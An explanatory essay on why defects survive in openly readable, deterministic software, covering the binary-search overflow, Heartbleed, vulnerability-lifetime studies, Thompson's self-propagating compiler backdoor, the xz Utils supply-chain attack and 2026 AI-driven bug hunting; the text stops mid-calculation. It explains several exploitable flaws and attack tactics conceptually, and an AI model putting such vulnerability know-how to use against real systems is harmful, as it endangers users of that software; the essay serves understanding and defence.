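# Why software fails despite full source access and exact reruns, and what that implies for neural networks

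## Source code, determinism and the case for predictable software

Source code is the text in which programmers write a program's instructions. Engineers who have it can read every line, run the program again on the same data, and record each step it takes. Large programs still go into use with flaws that nobody has noticed, and some of those flaws stay hidden for decades. Software engineers have long documented how this happens and what helps, and their experience is now relevant to neural networks, which engineers can also read and rerun.

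### Programs, states and failures

Programmers write source code in a language such as Java or C. A program called a compiler translates it into the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. A running program's state is all the values it holds in memory at one moment. Input is anything that reaches the program from outside, such as a keystroke, a file, a clock reading or a message from another machine. The current state and the input together determine the next state.

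Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* described computers as "discrete-state machines". Its smallest example was a wheel that clicks through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights at one of them. A table with a handful of entries covers everything the wheel can do. The computer then running at Manchester was the same type of machine, but it had about 2^165,000 possible states, a number roughly 50,000 digits long. Nobody could write out its table. Source code replaces the table with a few pages of rules that generate all the transitions without listing them.

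A program's behaviour can only be called wrong relative to a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the vocabulary that engineers use to describe how systems go wrong. A failure is an event in which the system departs from correct service. Its cause is a fault, which in software means a flaw in the code or the design, also called a defect or, informally, a bug. The fault leads to a failure by first producing an error, which is a wrong value somewhere in the program's state. If the program overwrites that value or never uses it, no failure follows.

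A defect can therefore sit in a program for years without any effect. Avižienis and colleagues call it dormant until a particular input activates it. They add that most defects left in large, complex software depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. The specification can also be at fault. A system may comply with it fully and still fail its users because the specification left something out.

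### Inspectability, determinism, replay and predictability

A system is inspectable if people can read every part of it and record every internal value while it runs. It is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always give the same result. Replay means running a recorded execution again, step for step, which works on a deterministic system as long as the recording includes every input. A system is predictable if people can correctly say what it will do on inputs and in conditions that nobody has tried yet.

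A program can be hard to predict even when its source code is available and its runs can be repeated exactly. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that all the consequences of running a program can "in principle" be found out from its text by deduction alone. That is true, but in practice somebody has to derive those consequences, and has to think of deriving the one that will matter.

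Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the mistake of assuming that when a mind learns a fact, it learns all the consequences at once. He wrote, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and put this down largely to calculations he had skipped or rushed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all" for humans and other finite agents.

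Anyone can predict what a deterministic program will do on a given input by running a copy first. Turing's paper supports this, since it explains how a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine. But each run covers only one input, and the operator has to know that input in advance, have time for the run, and be able to recognise a wrong answer. The runs don't establish anything general about the inputs that nobody thought to try.

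Access to source code can still help people predict what a program will do. Turing had a small program on the Manchester machine that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to work out from its answers what it would return for an untried number. Someone with the program's text could have found the answer by working through the instructions.

### The midpoint line in binary search

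A few characters of a very well-known program show how all this plays out. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list, much as a person finds a name in a printed directory: open it in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. The program keeps two markers, `low` and `high`, at the ends of the stretch that remains. It looks at the entry halfway between them and then moves one marker past that point. Even a list of a billion entries takes only about thirty looks. This line computes the halfway position:

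`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

The line is correct as school arithmetic, but Java stores each of these whole numbers in 32 binary digits. That allows 2^32 patterns, and about half of them stand for negative numbers, so the largest value is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Adding one to it gives −2,147,483,648, much as a mileage counter rolls over. When the sum of two positive numbers is too big, the stored result is the true sum minus 2^32. Programmers call this overflow, and Java does not report it. The language's official specification documents this behaviour, and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University quotes the specification in its coding rules.

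A bug report filed on 11 May 2004, now in the database of OpenJDK, the open-source edition of Java, included a short test program. The program makes a list of 1.1 billion entries, all zero except the last, which is 1, and then searches for the 1. The search should have returned position 1,099,999,999, counting from zero, but it crashed when it tried to look at position −1,064,671,149. The arithmetic is easy to follow by hand because `high`, the upper end of the search range, stays at 1,099,999,999 throughout.

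| Step | `low` | True value of `low + high` | Computed midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999 | −1,064,671,149 |

At the sixth step the true sum exceeds the limit, and the computer stores −2,129,342,297. Half of that, rounded down, is the position in the error message. (The code in the 2004 report halves the sum by shifting its binary digits one place, which rounds down. Dividing by 2 rounds towards zero and gives −1,064,671,148, which is also negative.) No list has a negative position, so Java halts with an error. The same bug in C has unpredictable results.

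Only very large lists can trigger the overflow. Both markers lie inside the list, so their sum is never more than twice the last position. In a list of 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, the last position is 2^30 − 1, so the sum is at most 2^31 − 2, which still fits. With one more entry, a search for the final item overflows. Most searches succeed even in an oversized list. In the list of 1.1 billion, only searches that end in the last 34,375,000 positions, one thirty-second of the list, overflow.

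On 2 June 2006, the engineer who had written Java's version publicized the defect in *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006). He wrote that nearly all published binary searches were broken, as were many programs that sort by repeatedly splitting a list in two. By his account, the defect had been in the Java code for "nine years or so" before it broke someone's program and was reported to Sun, the company behind Java. He called that report recent, but the one in the database is two years older than his post. He may have meant a later duplicate that is linked to it.

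Jon Bentley's older textbook version of binary search contained the same midpoint calculation. He used the algorithm to teach careful reasoning about programs in a magazine column, *Programming pearls* (Bentley, 1983), and again in a 1986 book of the same name. In the book, he argued step by step that the code was correct and then tested it, but the calculation went unnoticed for two decades.

Bentley had left a warning. Bertrand Meyer, a specialist in program correctness, points out in Communications of the ACM that Bentley called his proof "unfinished by some standards" in the original column and asked how one would show that the program was free of run-time errors, including "word overflow". Hoare had been more explicit in his 1969 paper. He cautioned that computer arithmetic differs from ordinary mathematical arithmetic, listed three ways a machine might treat an overflowing sum (stop,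 stay at the maximum, or wrap round), and noted that a proof holds only on machines that follow the rule it assumes. Readers could see the line of code, the arithmetic was documented, and the general danger had been described before Bentley's column, but they took `+` to mean ordinary addition.

The failure was also exactly repeatable, since the same list makes the sum wrap at the sixth step every time. The 2004 bug report says the bug "can be reproduced rarely", presumably because so few people had a list that long. After the program had failed once, repeating that run and inspecting the code led to a quick diagnosis, and the report already included a correct repair. Another repair, `low + (high - low) / 2`, gives the same midpoint without forming the large sum.

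Fixing the bug and testing the fix also caused small problems. Bloch's first suggested fix for C and C++ relied on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee, and he replaced it in February 2008 after Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed this out. Java's regression test for the bug, *Big.java* (Buchholz 2006), needs 25 gigabytes of memory to run properly. By default it uses lists of 1,071 entries, and the faulty line passes the test at that size.

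### Halpern's case for software

In *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, Mark Halpern (2005) argued that a missile shield was feasible and defended software against critics who called it inherently unreliable. Halpern, who had been programming for almost fifty years, called software the best-behaved tool anyone has ever made. Engineers can test it as often as they like without damaging it, and they can repair it cheaply, one piece at a time. It never wears out, and under identical conditions it always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Halpern concluded that nothing else offers as much potential for reliability.

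Halpern argues that so much software is bad because people choose to have it so, and that what is missing is the will and money to make it better. His copy of Microsoft Word cost about $200 and sometimes crashed. He guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy would cost nearer $2,000, and admitted that he probably would not buy it. Vendors know this and ship early. Because code is so easy to change, they also keep changing it, and every revision leaves the product untested again. Better methods had been available since at least 1968, when Douglas McIlroy proposed building programs from reusable modules. Halpern also cites a leading opponent, David Parnas, a computer scientist who doubted that missile-defence software could work. In a 1999 interview, Parnas recalled that a company manager had found a memo Parnas wrote for the company in 1969 and told him that it would be far ahead if it were following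 his advice.

Much of that argument is persuasive, although the $2,000 figure is a guess. The binary search defect partly fits it. A test on a billion entries was expensive to run in the 1990s, and hardly any customer would have paid for it. But price does not explain why Bentley missed the defect while writing a lesson in correctness, or why it remained when fixing it takes a few keystrokes.

The claim that software never wears out also needs a qualification, because an unchanged program can begin to fail when people use it on something new. The midpoint line stayed the same while the lists grew. As Bloch remarks, lists of a billion entries were inconceivable in the 1980s, but by 2006 they were common at Google.

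Halpern defines dependability as "consistency in reacting to given inputs", which is determinism, and by that measure the broken search was perfectly dependable. He concedes that proving software free of defects is "logically impossible". He calls software debugged if it was built with tools that rule out whole classes of common defects and then tested as hard as people can manage. A language whose whole numbers grow as needed is one such tool, and it would have removed the overflow without anyone having to notice it. This is a strong case for paying for better engineering, and it concerns what engineers do with their access to the code.

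Neural networks give engineers similar access. A network computes with weights, which are numbers set during training. People who have the weights can read every one, record every intermediate value, and repeat a run exactly if they control the conditions. Does that access alone let anyone predict what the network will do on untried inputs?

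## Why readers miss defects in open code

Anyone can read an open-source program's code and report mistakes to its developers. The programmer Eric Raymond thought this was a great advantage, writing in his late-1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Open-source developers keep a dated history of every change to their code, so researchers can see how long defects went unnoticed. They have mostly studied vulnerabilities, defects that an attacker can exploit, because public databases list them individually.

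### How long vulnerabilities last

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, drew on more than 45,000 active projects and six collections of reusable code packages for its report *Securing the world's software* (2021). In the year to September 2020, a vulnerability typically went 218 weeks (just over four years) before anyone disclosed it, and a fix typically followed in 4.4 weeks. GitHub warns that the 218-week figure is probably too high, because it counted from the earliest version listed as affected. Security notices often list every version before the fix, even though the mistake often entered the code much later.

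Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, collected 31,267 vulnerability reports for 14,675 packages, dated from 2017 to January 2025. They measured the time from the release of the first vulnerable version to the release of the first repaired one. The average ranged from 847 days for Rust packages to 1,473 days for Ruby packages. They could not measure it for C and C++, which have no common package system. Across the other languages, the average rose from 1,056 days to 1,956 over the period. Their dates also depend on the version ranges in security notices, many of them from GitHub's database, so the same upward bias may affect these averages.

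*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) used the code's history instead. It covered 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. It defined a vulnerability's lifetime as the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it.

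The date of a fix is usually on record, but the date of the mistake has to be estimated. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked up when the lines deleted by each fix had last been changed, and averaged those dates. If a fix only added lines, they used the lines on either side of the addition. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins developers had already traced. Single estimates could be wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out, and the average estimated time from mistake to fix was only 117 days too long.

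The average lifetime was 1,501 days and the median was 1,078. Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, had the shortest average, at 758 days. Tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic, had the longest, at 3,169 days. OpenSSL's average was 2,602 days, or about seven years.

### What the averages leave out

These studies can count only the vulnerabilities that somebody has found. Suppose programmers introduced ten in 2016, readers found six of them after two years each, and the other four are still hidden in 2026. A study would report an average lifetime of two years, but the true average is already more than five. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) reports a median lifetime of 4.18 years for 201 vulnerabilities in three encryption libraries, and describes its figures as lower bounds for this reason. AI systems have recently found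 defects that human readers had missed for many years, so such hidden defects certainly exist.

Estimates of how long bugs go unnoticed also depend on the sample. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) first examined Linux kernel bugs of all kinds fixed in 2025 and found an average lifetime of 2.8 years. When Qu included every traceable fix since 2005, 125,183 in all, the average fell to 2.1 years, because the first sample contained many old bugs that had only recently been found.

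Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average in Qu's data, and bugs introduced in 2022 only 0.8. Qu points out that this comparison is unfair, because nobody in 2026 can have found a 2022 bug after ten years. As a fairer measure, Qu uses the share of bugs that developers fixed within a year, which rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022. But it's hard to believe that nobody fixed a 2010 bug quickly. Qu could trace a bug only if the fix carried a tag naming the original mistake, and kernel developers didn't widely use these tags until some years later, so the data probably miss many quick fixes from 2010.

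Some code may also go almost unread. Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured how often developers revise old lines. Over 43 versions of Firefox, they changed about half of the C++ lines. Lohn fitted a curve to the data, and it levelled off at 78%, which suggests that the other 22% might never change. For JavaScript, the curve levelled off at 32%. People can read a line without changing it, so revision is a rough measure of attention.

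Lohn's model helps interpret the lifetimes. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that they closely follow an exponential distribution, so an old vulnerability is as likely to be found in the coming year as a new one. With an average lifetime of 1,501 days, about 9% of vulnerabilities would last longer than ten years. But if some code gets no attention, its vulnerabilities never enter the sample, and those in the rest of the code would still produce the same exponential pattern. We therefore can't use the measured lifetimes to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

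### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project announced a vulnerability that became known as Heartbleed. It had been in released versions since March 2012. According to Blessing and colleagues, up to 66% of websites were vulnerable when the news came out.

The defect was in a minor feature. Two computers with an encrypted connection sometimes need to check that the other is still there, so one sends a "heartbeat" message and the other sends the same content back. The message starts with one byte that gives its type and two bytes that state the length of the content. The content comes next, followed by at least 16 bytes of padding. On receiving a heartbeat, OpenSSL did the following:

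1. It read the stated length from the message.
2. It set aside enough memory for a reply of that length.
3. It copied that number of bytes into the reply, starting from the beginning of the content.
4. It sent the reply.

OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the message's actual size. If a message contained 5 bytes of content but gave the length as 500, the third step copied the 5 bytes and the next 495 in memory, which were mostly unrelated to the message and could include passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL's security notice, *SECADV 20140407* (2014), gave the maximum leak as 64 kilobytes, about the largest length two bytes can represent.

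NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards institute, gives the missing check. In simplified form, it is:

`1 + 2 + payload + 16 <= record_length`

Here `payload` is the stated length and `record_length` is the size of what arrived. A message with 5 bytes of content and a correct stated length has a total size of 24 bytes. It passes because the sum is also 24, which is not more than `record_length`. If the stated length of the same message is 500, the sum is 519, and the program should discard it. The check was missing from two files.

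*attack of the week openssl heartbleed* (2014), a post on a cryptography blog, called Heartbleed "a surprisingly small bug". It was still difficult to see, because each line did what it appeared to do. A reader had to remember that the stated length came from a stranger and might be false. The reader also had to know that the real size was in another variable, and that C's copying command copies as many bytes as the program requests without checking whether they belong together. Finally, the reader had to notice that no line compared the stated length with the real size. The bug in the binary search program was easier to see in one respect, because it was in a line that was present in the code.

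Missing input checks are a common cause of vulnerabilities. Developers removed the 3,663 vulnerabilities covered in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* mostly by adding code that checks inputs. On average, at least four separate changes contributed to each vulnerability, so even someone who carefully reviewed every change might never have seen the whole mistake at once.

Qu describes an even longer-lived example from the Linux kernel. In August 2006, a programmer fixing another bug removed a line and left out a comparison, `if (ct != last)`. Without it, the kernel could twice count the same item as in use but release it only once, and so never free its memory. The comparison was missing until August 2025. To reproduce the failure, a developer had to run a particular test in a loop for about twenty minutes.

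### Do many eyes help?

Code inspection typically catches about 60% of defects, although results vary widely, according to Barry Boehm and Victor Basili's review of the evidence in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001). If every reader independently caught 60% of the defects, five readers would together miss only about 1%, and Raymond's claim would be close to the truth.

But readers tend to overlook the same things, as they did with the midpoint line. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. These developers were also paid to read the code, whereas nobody has to read any particular part of an open-source project.

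The evidence that more readers catch more defects in open code is mixed. GitHub found that the most-used JavaScript packages had only low- or moderate-severity vulnerabilities that year, as one would expect if popular code gets more scrutiny. But some of the biggest PHP packages had critical ones, and GitHub concluded that these get through code review just as easily as minor ones. Akhavani and colleagues found that having more contributors did not necessarily reduce how long vulnerabilities lasted. The reader's skill may matter more than the number of readers. Pebblebed, the investment firm that published Qu's work, reports that 117 "super-reviewers" catch kernel bugs nearly twice as fast as everyone else.

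People do seem to find defects when they direct their attention at a specific program. The OpenSSL version that introduced Heartbleed has 1.76 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines added, compared with 0.77 to 1.2 for three other versions. Blessing and colleagues suspect this is partly because so many people examined the code after Heartbleed was announced. When Google's engineers made their own copy of OpenSSL, they deleted about 70% of the code, which removed 24 of 59 vulnerabilities without anyone having to notice them first.

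Shi, Zou and colleagues found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that the OpenBSD operating system became less vulnerable over 22 years, and Firefox over nine. They add that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

In a longer version of his claim, Raymond wrote that with enough testers and co-developers, people will quickly characterise almost every problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. This version is more plausible because it concerns problems that somebody has already noticed. OpenSSL released a fix for Heartbleed within a week of receiving the report. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a median fix time of 34 days for publicly listed vulnerabilities that developers fixed within a year. But projects with over a thousand authors took longer, with a median of 68 days, compared with 24 to 28 days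 in smaller projects.

### Does openness help attackers or defenders?

Attackers can read open code too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argues that, under certain assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The argument starts from how slowly testing improves a large program. Testers first find the defects that cause frequent failures. After a million hours, they have found most of those that would show up more than once in a million hours, and the rarer ones remain. In the standard model, the failure rate *E* after *t* hours of testing is roughly

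*E* ≈ *K* / *t*

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. To make the program ten times as reliable, people have to test it for ten times as long.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every defect λ times harder to find. In Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, he cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. If the defenders have already tested with the source and only the attackers lack it, the attackers' rate of success falls to *K* / (λ*t*). But if the defenders had no source either, their *t* hours of work were worth only *t*/λ hours. They have left more defects in the program, and the two effects cancel out:

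*E* ≈ *K* / (λ × *t*/λ) = *K* / *t*

In this model, access to the source makes the search several times faster, but it does not change the slow rate at which further work yields results.

Anderson lists the assumptions in the later version. There must be enough defects for statistics to work, the defects must be independent and follow the same distribution, people must discover them at random, and developers must fix them immediately. He stresses that real systems often depart from these conditions:

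- **Fixes are slow.** One study of IBM's mainframe operating systems found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them.
- **People don't search at random.** Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, while security failures often occur in dull parts of a program, such as device drivers. A hostile government can pay experts to study exactly those parts.
- **Defects can be related.** Few outsiders examined the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more.
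- **Open code may start out better.** Programmers may take more care when they know that strangers will read their work, and users may send more useful bug reports.

Large numbers of rare defects are especially hard for defenders to deal with. Anderson imagines a program with a million defects, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours on average. Together they cause a failure about every thousand hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find a defect. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand defects, and the chance that the attacker's is among them is about one in a thousand.

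### When the source is not the whole program

Anyone who relies on reading source code assumes that the running program was built only from that code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how this assumption can fail. A compiler is itself a program, built with an earlier compiler.

Thompson described a compiler that recognises the source code of the Unix login program and secretly adds a second password that always works. It also recognises the compiler's own source code and adds both tricks to any new compiler it builds. Once this compiler is installed, its author can delete the tricks from the source. The source code of both programs then looks clean, but anyone who rebuilds them with the installed compiler gets the secret password again.

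In 2024 somebody exploited a simpler gap between source and program in xz Utils, compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Under the name Jia Tan, they had contributed useful work for about two years and become a maintainer of the project. They hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, so people who read only the repository could not see how the attack worked. GitHub had described the general tactic years earlier, saying that attackers often tamper with software at the point of distribution because they know mature projects review changes carefully.

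Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the attack in March 2024, before most Linux users had received the affected versions. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, and access to the code and release files helped him trace the delay to xz.

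## What AI code readers found in 2026, and how much remains

In 2026, AI systems began finding vulnerabilities in well-known programs far faster than people had. Much of the code was old, and anyone could have read it for years. This makes the year a natural experiment, in which the code and the access to it stayed the same while the reader improved. The experiment is imperfect because companies also spent heavily on the search, and the AI systems ran the programs as well as reading them. But people had always been free to do both.

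### Two old defects

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. It also launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own team searched for flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw and ran the program to test it, repeating this until it either had a flaw to report or stopped without finding one. The team assigned each copy of the model a different file so that the copies wouldn't all find the same bug. They started with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain one.

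One search uncovered a 27-year-old defect in the network code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When a computer sends data over the internet, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has accepted reports of separate stretches, such as bytes 1–10 and 15–20. It keeps a list of the gaps between them, which it may have to send again. Three things went wrong together:

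1. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible, but not the start.
2. Byte numbers wrap round to zero after about 4.3 billion, so OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by going the shorter way round the circle.
3. If one report closed the only gap on the list and also opened a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new gap to an entry that it had just deleted, and the system crashed.

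In the third situation, the stretch starts both before the gap and after the last byte received. This is possible because byte numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. Going the shorter way round, 8 o'clock is five hours after 3 o'clock and five hours before 1 o'clock. The comparison works for genuine byte numbers, which are always close together, but because the check was missing, OpenBSD also accepted numbers from the far side of the circle.

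The defect combines an omitted check, as in Heartbleed, with wrapping arithmetic, as in the binary search bug. Carlini and colleagues note that the omitted check is usually harmless on its own. To see the danger, a reader had to connect it with the comparison and question whether a condition that seemed contradictory really was.

The other defect was in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses to process video. In a common video format, each picture has one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each small block belongs to. The largest number a table entry can hold is 65,535, which FFmpeg uses to mean "no slice". But the counter that numbers the slices can go higher, so in a picture with enough slices, a real slice gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbour and writes outside its own memory. The mistake dates from 2003,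 and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, though not a critical one.

Developers had tested FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, which means automatically running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. According to Anthropic's Glasswing announcement, automated tests had run the faulty line about five million times. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per picture, and the line works correctly on all of them.

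### Firefox and the yearly count

AI models have found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox alone. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in a first evaluation.

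OpenAI's specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found another 81 Firefox vulnerabilities by early November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla rated these high severity too. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that the model helped show 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought.

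The total for all software also jumped. Researchers and companies list publicly known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares two counts. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had reached 100,222 on the afternoon of 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching.

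These totals are only a rough guide to how many old defects were found, because they include defects in new code and because counting methods have changed. Mozilla used to group the memory bugs it found internally under one CVE, but now publishes a separate notice for each, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They add that companies don't have to register the vulnerabilities they find in their own products, so CVE counts alone are an unreliable measure of security.

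The number of vulnerabilities used in attacks has grown more slowly than the number published. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of vulnerabilities used in attacks rose 37%. Microsoft's October release listed 1,415 vulnerabilities, and attackers had already used one of them.

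### How many of Glasswing's finds are real, and how many have developers fixed?

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models have found in open-source software, and the headline count on 2 November was 37,966. A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argued that the results fell far short of the publicity. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and counted 217 fixes.

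Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's analysis against the dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism rests on a misreading. The main differences are these:

| Measure | VulnCheck's reading | Anthropic's figures and definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 37,966 findings | 37,966 candidates, counted before anyone has reviewed them |
| Disclosed | 7,349 "made public" | 5,087 reported to developers |
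| Fixed | 217 | 629 |
| Duplicates | 1,654, blamed on other people finding the bugs first | Repeats among Anthropic's own findings |
| Confirmed as real | 94.2%, which VulnCheck doubts | 94.2% of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed |

The figure of 217 comes from a separate ledger, where most entries are coded fingerprints that give no details of the bug. The dashboard's 629 covers every reported vulnerability that developers have since fixed. VulnCheck noticed the mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Over the next two months, the ledger's count of fixes rose by only 15, while the dashboard's rose by 208.

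Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in a way that weakens VulnCheck's explanation that the bugs had remained for so long that others found them. Fixes have still been slow. By 22 May, developers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, or 6%, according to a message quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November the share was 12%.

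VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is better supported. Outside firms have reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, so the 94.2% rate doesn't apply to the rest. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to developers who asked for everything, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess the other nine.

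People also disagree about how serious the findings are. Experts hired by Carlini and colleagues reviewed 198 reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But Cornelißen cites a later analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the developers responsible for the software rated only 51.3% that way.

Finding a candidate bug now takes little effort, but somebody still has to decide whether it is real, repair the code, and check that the repair works. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Hurried patching can also cause problems, and Hendrix and Faler mention reports linking it to a run of outages in November.

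### Could developers find every defect?

Mozilla concluded from the 271 Firefox fixes that "the defects are finite" and that developers were at last becoming able to find them all. It argued that Firefox's developers had built the browser in separate parts that people can reason about. Mythos Preview had matched the best human researchers in every category of vulnerability, and Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite researcher could not have found. If machines can now find everything such a researcher could, attackers lose the advantage they had from spending months on a single bug.

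Any program has a finite number of lines, so the first half of Mozilla's claim is easy to accept. Finding all the defects is harder, because developers keep adding new ones. When the numbers are steady, the relationship is simple:

vulnerabilities present = new ones per year × average years each one lasts

Suppose developers introduce 100 vulnerabilities a year. If each lasts four years, roughly the average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, the program contains about 400 at any time. If better readers cut the average to three months, it contains about 25. The number reaches zero only if developers stop introducing vulnerabilities or catch every one before release.

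GPT-6 Cyber made its 81 finds about six months after Mozilla's post. They don't disprove the claim, since Mozilla had said its work wasn't finished, and some of the 81 may have been in code written after April. But finding 271 vulnerabilities was not evidence that few remained.

AI also writes a growing share of new code. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that such code was improving only slowly. Mozilla itself warned in a footnote that AI-written programs might grow beyond what humans can understand, and that their bugs could become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

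Repairs can introduce defects too. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) describes a study by the software company 1Password of AI fixes for complex vulnerabilities. The AI systems fully repaired the flaw without otherwise changing the program's behaviour in 26.0% of cases. In 53.9%, they failed to repair it, added a new vulnerability, or both. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the study and objected that some of the instructions had told the AI to apply the wrong fix or not to test its work. It found that 86% of the fixes blocked the attack supplied with the test. The 26.0% and 86% figures measure different things, because a fix can block one attack and still leave another open or break something else.

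The flood may ease. The Cisco researchers expect it to level off once AI has worked through the old code, and Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the rush of AI-prompted fixes has peaked.

### Estimating what remains

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals that they can't see all at once. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch 100, mark them, and put them back. Later they catch 50 more. If 10 of those have marks, then about a fifth of all the fish are marked, so the lake has about 500. The method also works for defects when two or more readers search the same code. The less their findings overlap, the more defects they have probably missed.

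In November 2026, the security company Echo published a test in which three AI models searched the same versions of three widely used open-source projects, two Java libraries and a JavaScript package (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. They produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no input could reach, 121 distinct issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and 1 by all three.

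The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that estimates a total from such counts. It uses the number of different issues found (*D*), the number that turned up once (*f*₁), and the number that turned up twice (*f*₂):

*N* ≈ *D* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 121 + 100² / (2 × 20) = 371

That version suits a large number of searches. With only three, a correction multiplies the added term by 2/3:

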